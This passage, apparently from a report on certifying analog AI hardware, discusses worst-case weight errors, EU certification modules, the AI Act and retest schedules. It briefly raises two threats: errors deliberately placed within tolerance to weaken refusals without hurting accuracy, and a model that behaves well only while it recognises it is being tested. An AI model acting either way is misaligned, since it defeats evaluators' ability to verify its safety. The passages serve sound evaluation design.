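The 2022 paper concludes that safety-critical users may have to test every chip, because random sampling may not be good enough. The same group later raised the objection that a real chip is unlikely to be anywhere near the worst case. *Improving Realistic Worst-Case Performance of NVCiM DNN Accelerators* (Yan, Qin and colleagues, 2023) puts the probability below 10<sup>−100</sup> and says that users can safely ignore it in common natural environments. A probability that small is plausible if cells err independently, as both papers assume. If each cell is equally likely to err in either direction, the chance that even 333 chosen cells all err in the harmful direction is below 10<sup>−100</sup>. The 2026 review concedes that such combinations "may be exceedingly rare".

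The objection seems right for accidental errors, and the random simulations support it. If none of 100,000 simulated chips collapsed, fewer than about 1 in 33,000 real chips would, at 95% confidence, provided the simulation resembles the factory. A dozen ordinary questions would also be enough to detect a chip that gets nearly everything wrong.

The search results are more troubling if someone chooses the errors deliberately. A person who controls the writing of the weights could, in principle, place a harmful combination of errors within the permitted limits, and every cell would pass its check. The published searches were for errors that destroy accuracy, and that loss is easy to notice. Someone could instead search for errors that weaken refusals but leave accuracy unchanged, and an evaluator could not find the altered device by sampling others. The argument from independence also does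 not cover errors with a common cause, such as a fault in the writing equipment that shifts thousands of cells together, though there is no particular reason to expect such a fault to produce the worst pattern.

Yan, Qin and colleagues propose using the *k-th percentile performance*, the level that all but the worst *k*% of devices exceed, instead of the absolute worst case. If the first percentile of accuracy is 91.2%, 99% of devices do better than that. To estimate the first percentile, they simulate 10,000 chips, sort them by accuracy and take the accuracy of the hundredth from the bottom. This estimate is within 0.9 percentage points of the true value at 95% confidence.

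First-percentile accuracy can show differences between training methods that an average or an absolute worst case would hide. At one moderate level of simulated error, a digit classifier with ordinary training had a first-percentile accuracy of 70.7%, compared with 99.0% without errors. Noise-aware training raised it to 95.6%. The paper's own method, which caps the random errors on one side during training so that they no longer average zero, reached 96.0%. At twice the error, the three methods reached 19.8%, 66.0% and 77.8%, respectively.

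The first percentile is a better basis for a claim about a fleet than the absolute worst case, because ordinary manufacturing can produce devices that perform at that level. However, it places no limit on how badly the 1% of devices below it perform, which is 50 devices in a fleet of 5,000. It is also easy to estimate only in simulation. On physical hardware, an evaluator who makes no assumption about the distribution needs to test 299 devices to put a 95% confidence limit on the first percentile. With 20 devices, the same method can put that limit only on about the fourteenth percentile.

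## Certifying a device, a design or a production line

Few buyers or regulators will check an evaluator's calculations, so they rely on a certificate, which must state whether it covers one unit, a design or everything a factory makes. No authority is known to have certified a device-bound model, so this section draws on the law on other products, on aviation and medicine, and on AI laws written for digital models. The figures in the worked examples are invented.

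### Four routes in European product law

The European Union lists its standard certification procedures, called modules, in Decision 768/2008/EC. Legislators choose from the list when they write a law on a particular product. They must match the procedure to the product's risks and avoid any that would be too burdensome for those risks.

The European Union's *Directive 2014/32/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) applies the modules to measuring instruments such as water meters and taximeters. In each of the four modules described here, the manufacturer chooses a *notified body*, an organisation that a national authority has approved to examine products.

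In a *type examination* (module B), the notified body examines the design. It can test a complete specimen, test only the critical parts and study the documents, or rely on the documents alone. The certificate lasts ten years and is renewable. Design changes that could affect compliance need additional approval. Type examination covers only the design, so the manufacturer must combine it with a module that covers production.

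One such module is *production quality assurance* (module D), in which the notified body approves the factory's system for making and testing the instruments. At least one of the body's auditors must have experience with the technology. The body then audits the factory regularly and may also visit unannounced and test instruments, but it does not have to test each one.

The alternative is *product verification* (module F), in which the notified body tests either every instrument or a random sample from each lot, as the manufacturer prefers. The directive sets two limits for sampling. A lot with a 95% chance of acceptance must have less than 1% faulty instruments, and a lot with a 5% chance must have less than 7%. A notified body could meet both limits by testing 42 instruments from a large lot and accepting the lot only if all of them pass. It would then accept a lot with 7% faulty instruments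 4.7% of the time, but it would also reject a lot with 1% faulty about a third of the time. Testing 88 instruments and allowing two failures is fairer to the manufacturer, because the body would accept the lot with 1% faulty 94% of the time and still accept the lot with 7% faulty only 4.9% of the time.

Once a lot passes, every instrument in it counts as approved except the sampled ones that failed, so a customer can receive a faulty meter with a valid mark. The manufacturer also has to keep each lot homogeneous, which is realistic for devices that share weights and come from one production run, but not for devices that each learned something different.

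*Unit verification* (module G) needs no type certificate. The notified body studies the documents for one instrument, tests that instrument and certifies it alone.

Much of what the directive requires of an instrument would also make sense for an analog AI device. The instrument's error must stay within a fixed limit under operating conditions that the manufacturer states, including a temperature range. Differences between repeated measurements must be small compared with that limit. The instrument must remain stable for a period that the manufacturer estimates, and any interference with a critical part must leave evidence.

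However, a water meter measures one quantity, and every reading has a correct value. Its error usually changes smoothly with the flow, so tests at a few flow rates cover the whole range. A language model accepts an unlimited variety of requests, and a safe answer to one is weak evidence that the next will be safe. Under the directive, examiners also generally vary one condition at a time, such as temperature or supply voltage. On an analog chip, a warm array and a low voltage might together cause failures that neither causes alone, so evaluators should test combinations too.

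### Aircraft, cell therapies and pilots

Aviation authorities issue separate approvals for a design, its production and each aircraft. They grant a type certificate for the design after analysis and tests, and approve the factory if its quality system ensures that it can reproduce the design reliably. Each finished aircraft needs its own certificate of airworthiness, which stays valid only if the aircraft is maintained. If a dangerous fault appears in one aircraft, the authority can order every owner of that type to inspect or repair theirs. A similar power would be useful for device-bound models, because an attack that works on one device may work on many.

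The rest is hard to apply to AI because it depends on inspectors knowing what to look for. Aircraft engineers can calculate how much a crack weakens a wing, and they design the wing with strength to spare. Nobody can yet calculate which weight errors will make a language model stop refusing dangerous requests. Maintenance also keeps an aircraft close to its approved design, but an individually trained device has no approved set of weights to return to.

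CAR-T therapies, which are cancer treatments usually made from the patient's own immune cells, are a closer match for individually trained devices. The process is the same for every patient, but the batches differ because the patients' cells do. Regulators approve the product and its manufacturing process on the evidence of clinical trials, and the manufacturer still tests each batch before release. The tests check, for example, that enough of the cells are alive, that they are free of contamination and that they respond to their target. Testing uses up some of the cells, and a very ill patient cannot wait long for the results.

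Doctors sometimes give a patient a batch of CAR-T cells that has failed a release test, because making another would take too long or might not succeed. The owner of a one-off AI device that failed its examination would have a similar reason to use it anyway. But the patient can consent to the risk, while an AI device may harm people who never agreed to its use. CAR-T manufacturers can also compare a batch's test results with earlier patients' outcomes, and no such record exists for device-bound AI.

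A device that keeps learning is more like a pilot than a product. Examiners cannot inspect what a pilot has learned, so they judge performance in written exams and test flights. The licence limits which aircraft the pilot may fly. Airline pilots also take simulator checks, typically every six months, and have regular medical examinations. Every part of this system could apply to a learning device, including the limits on use.

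The weakness of a skills test is that it measures ability but not intent. The co-pilot who deliberately crashed a Germanwings airliner in 2015, killing all 150 people on board, had passed his skill checks. Similarly, an AI model that recognised a test could behave well during the test and badly afterwards. Pilot examiners also have a century of experience with human errors and can assume that candidates share a common biology, whereas two individually trained devices might fail in unrelated ways.

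### Which route suits which device

The best route depends mainly on how much of a device's behaviour the design determines.

| Kind of device | Suitable route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shared-weight | Type examination of the weights and hardware tolerances, then production quality assurance or sampling from each lot | All units should hold the same weights, so results carry over if the physical errors are small |
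| Tuned | Type examination that includes the tuning procedure, then a test of every tuned unit | Each unit has its own adjustments, which may restore accuracy without restoring refusals |
| Individually trained | Unit verification | Units share a circuit and a learning rule, but not what they learned |
| Any device that keeps learning | Unit verification with an early expiry date and repeated checks | The device that passed the test gradually becomes a different one |

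A developer could qualify individually trained devices for a cheaper certification route by showing that the same training reliably produces the same behaviour. The developer would need to test many units, including for refusals and rare failures. Devices that share weights would need individual tests if their safety behaviour varied as much as it did in Büchel and colleagues' simulation of the original Llama-3.2-1B.

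Production quality assurance is the weakest of these routes when nobody knows which measurements predict safety. A factory can follow every procedure, check every conductance and still ship a device that complies with harmful requests. Testing a sample of devices from each lot at least checks their behaviour directly.

### The cost of examining every unit

One objection to unit verification is the time and equipment it requires. If 10,000 devices each need a two-day examination, they will occupy 100 test stations for 200 days.

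Whether a two-day examination is affordable depends on the price of the device. If a station costs $500 a day to run, the examination adds $1,000 per device, which is 0.1% of the price of a million-dollar machine but five times the price of a $200 chip. The delay is tolerable for an expensive machine, since it takes up about 0.1% of a five-year working life. Retesting costs more in the long run. If every certificate lasts six months, the fleet needs 40,000 days of testing a year, enough to keep 110 stations busy.

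The objection is much stronger for rare failures. At 30 seconds an attempt, two days of testing without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,900. Ruling out rates above 1 in 100,000 takes 104 days per device, so the same 100 stations would need 28 years to test the fleet.

A compromise is to examine the design thoroughly and give each unit a short test. The European Union's decision already has a procedure of this kind in module C1, where a type examination covers the design and every item then undergoes one or more tests of specific features. The manufacturer may have its own accredited in-house body run these tests, so an AI regulator that wanted independent results would have to remove that option.

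Suppose 300 of the 10,000 devices are faulty. A two-hour test catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. Every flagged device then gets the two-day examination, which identifies all the faulty ones among them.

| Plan | Time on 100 stations | Faulty devices that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Two-day examination of every device | 200 days | 0 |
| Two-hour test, then two days for flagged devices | 18 days | 30 |
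| The same, if the short test catches only 20% of faulty devices | 13 days | 240 |

The compromise cuts testing time by more than 90%, but only the first version of the short test makes the fleet much safer. A short test of general accuracy could easily perform like the second version if the fault mainly affected refusals.

The evaluators therefore have to measure what share of faulty devices the short test catches, by giving both tests to the same units during the design examination. A random sample of 59 would contain only one or two faulty devices, too few to tell a catch rate of 90% from one of 20%. The evaluators could ask the developer to damage some units deliberately, for example by setting clusters of cells to the wrong values, and see which faults the short test misses. This would not cover kinds of fault that nobody thought to create.

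The compromise works best for devices that share weights, and for tuned devices if the design examination covers the tuning procedure. The design examination provides so little evidence about an individually trained device that a two-hour test can't supply the rest of the evidence needed to certify it.

### What AI law currently examines

The EU AI Act requires *high-risk AI systems* to undergo a *conformity assessment*, a check that a product meets its legal requirements. High-risk systems include those for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and biometric identification, and safety components of certain products already covered by EU law, such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for the product-related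 ones. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and national certification arrangements as reasons for changing the Act.

Many high-risk systems will not need an outside examiner. Under the Act's conformity rules, in *Article 43*, developers of biometric systems can assess themselves if they have fully applied the relevant standards. Otherwise, they need a notified body. Developers of systems in the other seven Annex III categories always assess themselves. AI in products such as medical devices follows the procedure in the law for that product, which may involve a notified body.

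The assessment centres on documents and the developer's quality management. The Act also allows a notified body, where one is involved, to run tests and, as a last resort, to see the trained model and its parameters. For an individually trained analog device, seeing the parameters would mean measuring them. The July regulation lists codes for the kinds of AI that a notified body is competent to assess, such as systems that process text or learn from their environment. None of the codes concerns analog hardware, so a body could qualify to assess text systems without employing anyone who can measure conductance.

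General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, do not go through this procedure. Their developers have separate duties, which for the most capable models include evaluation.

Article 43 requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. Recital 128, an explanatory passage of the Act, gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance and so require a new assessment. Changes to a system that keeps learning after sale do not count as substantial modifications if the developer determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

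This exception could suit analog devices if developers set measurable limits on the permitted changes. For example, a developer could document that routine recalibration changes no more than 1% of reference answers, and the assessor could check this over several cycles. A promise that the device will "continue to improve" would not be enough, because it sets no limit. Drift is harder to classify because nobody chooses it. The safest reading is that a developer should document the expected drift in advance and treat anything beyond it as a reason for reassessment.

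The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These audits assess a company, so they are more like production quality assurance than unit verification.

Brundage and colleagues argue that tests of isolated models miss risks from information security, computing hardware and management decisions, which an audit of the company could examine. If the company makes analog devices, the auditor could also check its calibration records and how it handles failed units. But a satisfactory annual audit of the company would not show that any particular device was safe.

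### Whether "model" means a design or a unit

In product law, "model" usually means a design. Under the measuring instruments directive, the manufacturer of a series declares conformity for an "instrument model", but after unit verification the declaration identifies the individual instrument. In AI law, a model is a trained network, and legislators have had little reason to ask whether they mean the network's specification or one copy of it.

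The AI Act supports reading "system" as either a design or a single installed unit. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless they undergo "significant changes in their designs", though those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. The exemption's wording suggests that a system is a design. But Article 43 requires a new assessment of a substantially modified system even if its current user continues using it, which fits a single installed unit better.

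If the model is the design, a developer of individually trained devices could assess one device and sell 5,000 others that had learned different things. If each unit is a model, the developer would have to assess every one. A sensible interpretation would treat devices as one model only as far as the developer can show that they behave alike.

Thresholds based on computing power raise the same question. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, a standard type of digital calculation. An analog circuit that learns through changing voltages doesn't literally perform any. Even if regulators agreed on an equivalent, they would have to decide whether to count each unit's training separately or add up the training of the whole fleet.

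### What analog AI would need under the AI Act

Kiener, Bozenhard and colleagues (2026), in *The ethics of analog AI*, consider how three of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems would apply to analog hardware. Article 9 requires developers to manage risks throughout a system's life. Kiener and colleagues think analog systems would need more frequent checks and recalibration than digital ones, and clear limits on where and how people use them.

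Article 14 requires effective human oversight. Operators have to know when to trust a system and when to stop it, which is harder if devices differ or deteriorate. Kiener and colleagues recommend simple tolerances, checks that operators can do on the spot, and a clear procedure for reporting problems. A nurse using an analog diagnostic device, for example, might run ten known cases each morning and stop using the device if it got more than one wrong.

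Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers of analog systems would have to show that performance stays stable as the hardware ages and its surroundings change. They would also have to protect the device against both ordinary hacking and interference with its physical signals.

These proposals are reasonable, but the paper is a conceptual analysis and does not test them on a device. It gives no number for "more frequent", and that number has to come from measured drift. It also does not discuss the cost of retesting after each recalibration.

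Kiener and colleagues conclude that digital AI is better where a system must reliably follow particular values, and that analog AI may be safer where the main danger is a powerful system copying itself. Analog devices with shared weights offer little protection against copying, because their weights also exist as a file. Individually trained devices offer more, but they are also the hardest to certify.

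### What a certificate should state

A certificate for a single device should let a buyer check that it applies to the device in front of them, today and for the intended use. The table gives an example.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Device | Unit 0147 of design K2, revision 3, with the serial numbers of its 16 array boards |
| Proof of identity | Fingerprint recorded on 12 March 2029; seal number 88213 |
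| Condition during the test | Learning off; 10 to 21 days after calibration; hash of the correction settings |
| Result | Complied with 7 of 5,000 harmful requests; 95% upper bound 0.26% |
| Limits of use | 18 to 27°C; English text only; no control of other equipment |
| Expiry | 1 September 2029 or 400 million tokens, whichever comes first |
| Not covered | Other units, new types of attack, and behaviour after further learning |

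A certificate for a design would list the revision, the tolerances, the tuning procedure and the factories instead of the serial number. It should also state how many units the evaluators tested and how they chose them. A fleet certificate needs the range of serial numbers and the share of devices that the claim covers.

The certificate should state the limits of use, as well as the full report. Under the measuring instruments directive, a notified body generally needs the manufacturer's agreement before releasing its type examination report. If AI evaluators work under a similar rule, a buyer may see only the certificate.

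Developers should also have to disclose failed attempts at certification. The directive requires a manufacturer applying for type examination to declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop AI companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Repeated attempts are a particular problem for noisy devices, because a unit slightly over the limit may pass by luck on a repeat test.

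### What should trigger a retest

An expiry date accounts for gradual change, but some events should suspend a certificate immediately. The response to an event should depend on what it could have altered.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Transport | Run the reference questions and electrical checks on arrival; do a full retest if the results fall outside the agreed range |
| Recalibration | Recalculate the certified failure rate with new questions, unless the original test covered several calibration cycles |
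| Repair | Run the reference questions after replacing a fan or power supply; do a full retest after work on arrays or converters |
| Further learning | Do a full retest, unless the change stays within limits that the evaluators examined beforehand |
| Failed reference questions | Stop relying on the device, repeat the questions to rule out noise, then do a full retest if the failures persist |

Someone has to notice these events. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining occasional thorough assessments with reviews after major changes and automated monitoring of whatever changes quickly. On an analog device, software could record the temperature, any recalibrations and the device's answers to a few reference questions each day. The evaluator should receive these records directly, because a developer that alone decides whether an event counts can keep using an outdated certificate.

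If one device repeatedly fails reference questions, others in the fleet may have the same fault. The developer should then test other units from the same batch, as an aviation authority would order inspections of other aircraft of the same type.

### Setting a retest interval from a measured rate of change

For a gradual change, evaluators can calculate the interval from how close the device is to its limit and how fast it is approaching:

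interval = (limit − upper bound on the current error rate) / upper bound on the rate of increase

Suppose the limit on the error rate is 6%. The evaluators ask a device 10,000 questions and find an error rate of 4.0%. Sixty days later, they ask another 10,000 questions of equal difficulty and find 4.6%. The best estimate of the increase is 0.6 percentage points in 60 days. At that rate, the device would reach 6% after another 140 days.

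But both measurements are uncertain. The 95% upper bound on the current error rate is 4.94%, and the upper bound on the increase is 1.07 points in 60 days. At that rate, the remaining margin of 1.06 points would last only about 59 days. The evaluators should therefore retest the device after 59 days, not 140, and can extend the interval if later measurements show slower change. At 30 seconds a question, each measurement takes three and a half days, so this device would spend about 6% of its time being tested.

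The formula assumes that the error rate rises steadily, which may not be true. Drift in phase-change memory slows with time. If a device's error rate rises by half a percentage point for every tenfold increase in the time since its memory was written, it might go from 4.0% after one day to 4.5% after ten days, 5.0% after 100 and 5.5% after 1,000. An evaluator who drew a straight line through the first two points would expect 5.5% after only 28 days. Wear can follow the opposite pattern, with little change for years and then rapid failure, so a straight line through early measurements would give an interval that is far too long. Evaluators therefore need measurements at several ages, ideally including some from older units.

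When one retest interval applies to a whole fleet, evaluators should base it on the fastest-changing devices. If they used the average rate of change without a safety margin, about half the devices could exceed the limit before their retest. They could instead give each device its own interval, but they would then have to measure every device at least twice.

For a device that keeps learning, the number of interactions is usually a better measure of the interval between examinations than the number of days. A device that answers a million questions a week can change more in a month than a rarely used one does in years. But the formula applies only to gradual change. A single unusual conversation might teach the device something dangerous the day after it passes, and no interval calculated from past averages would prevent that. If such a failure would be serious, the developer should switch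 learning off between examinations or keep the device to uses where a person checks its output.
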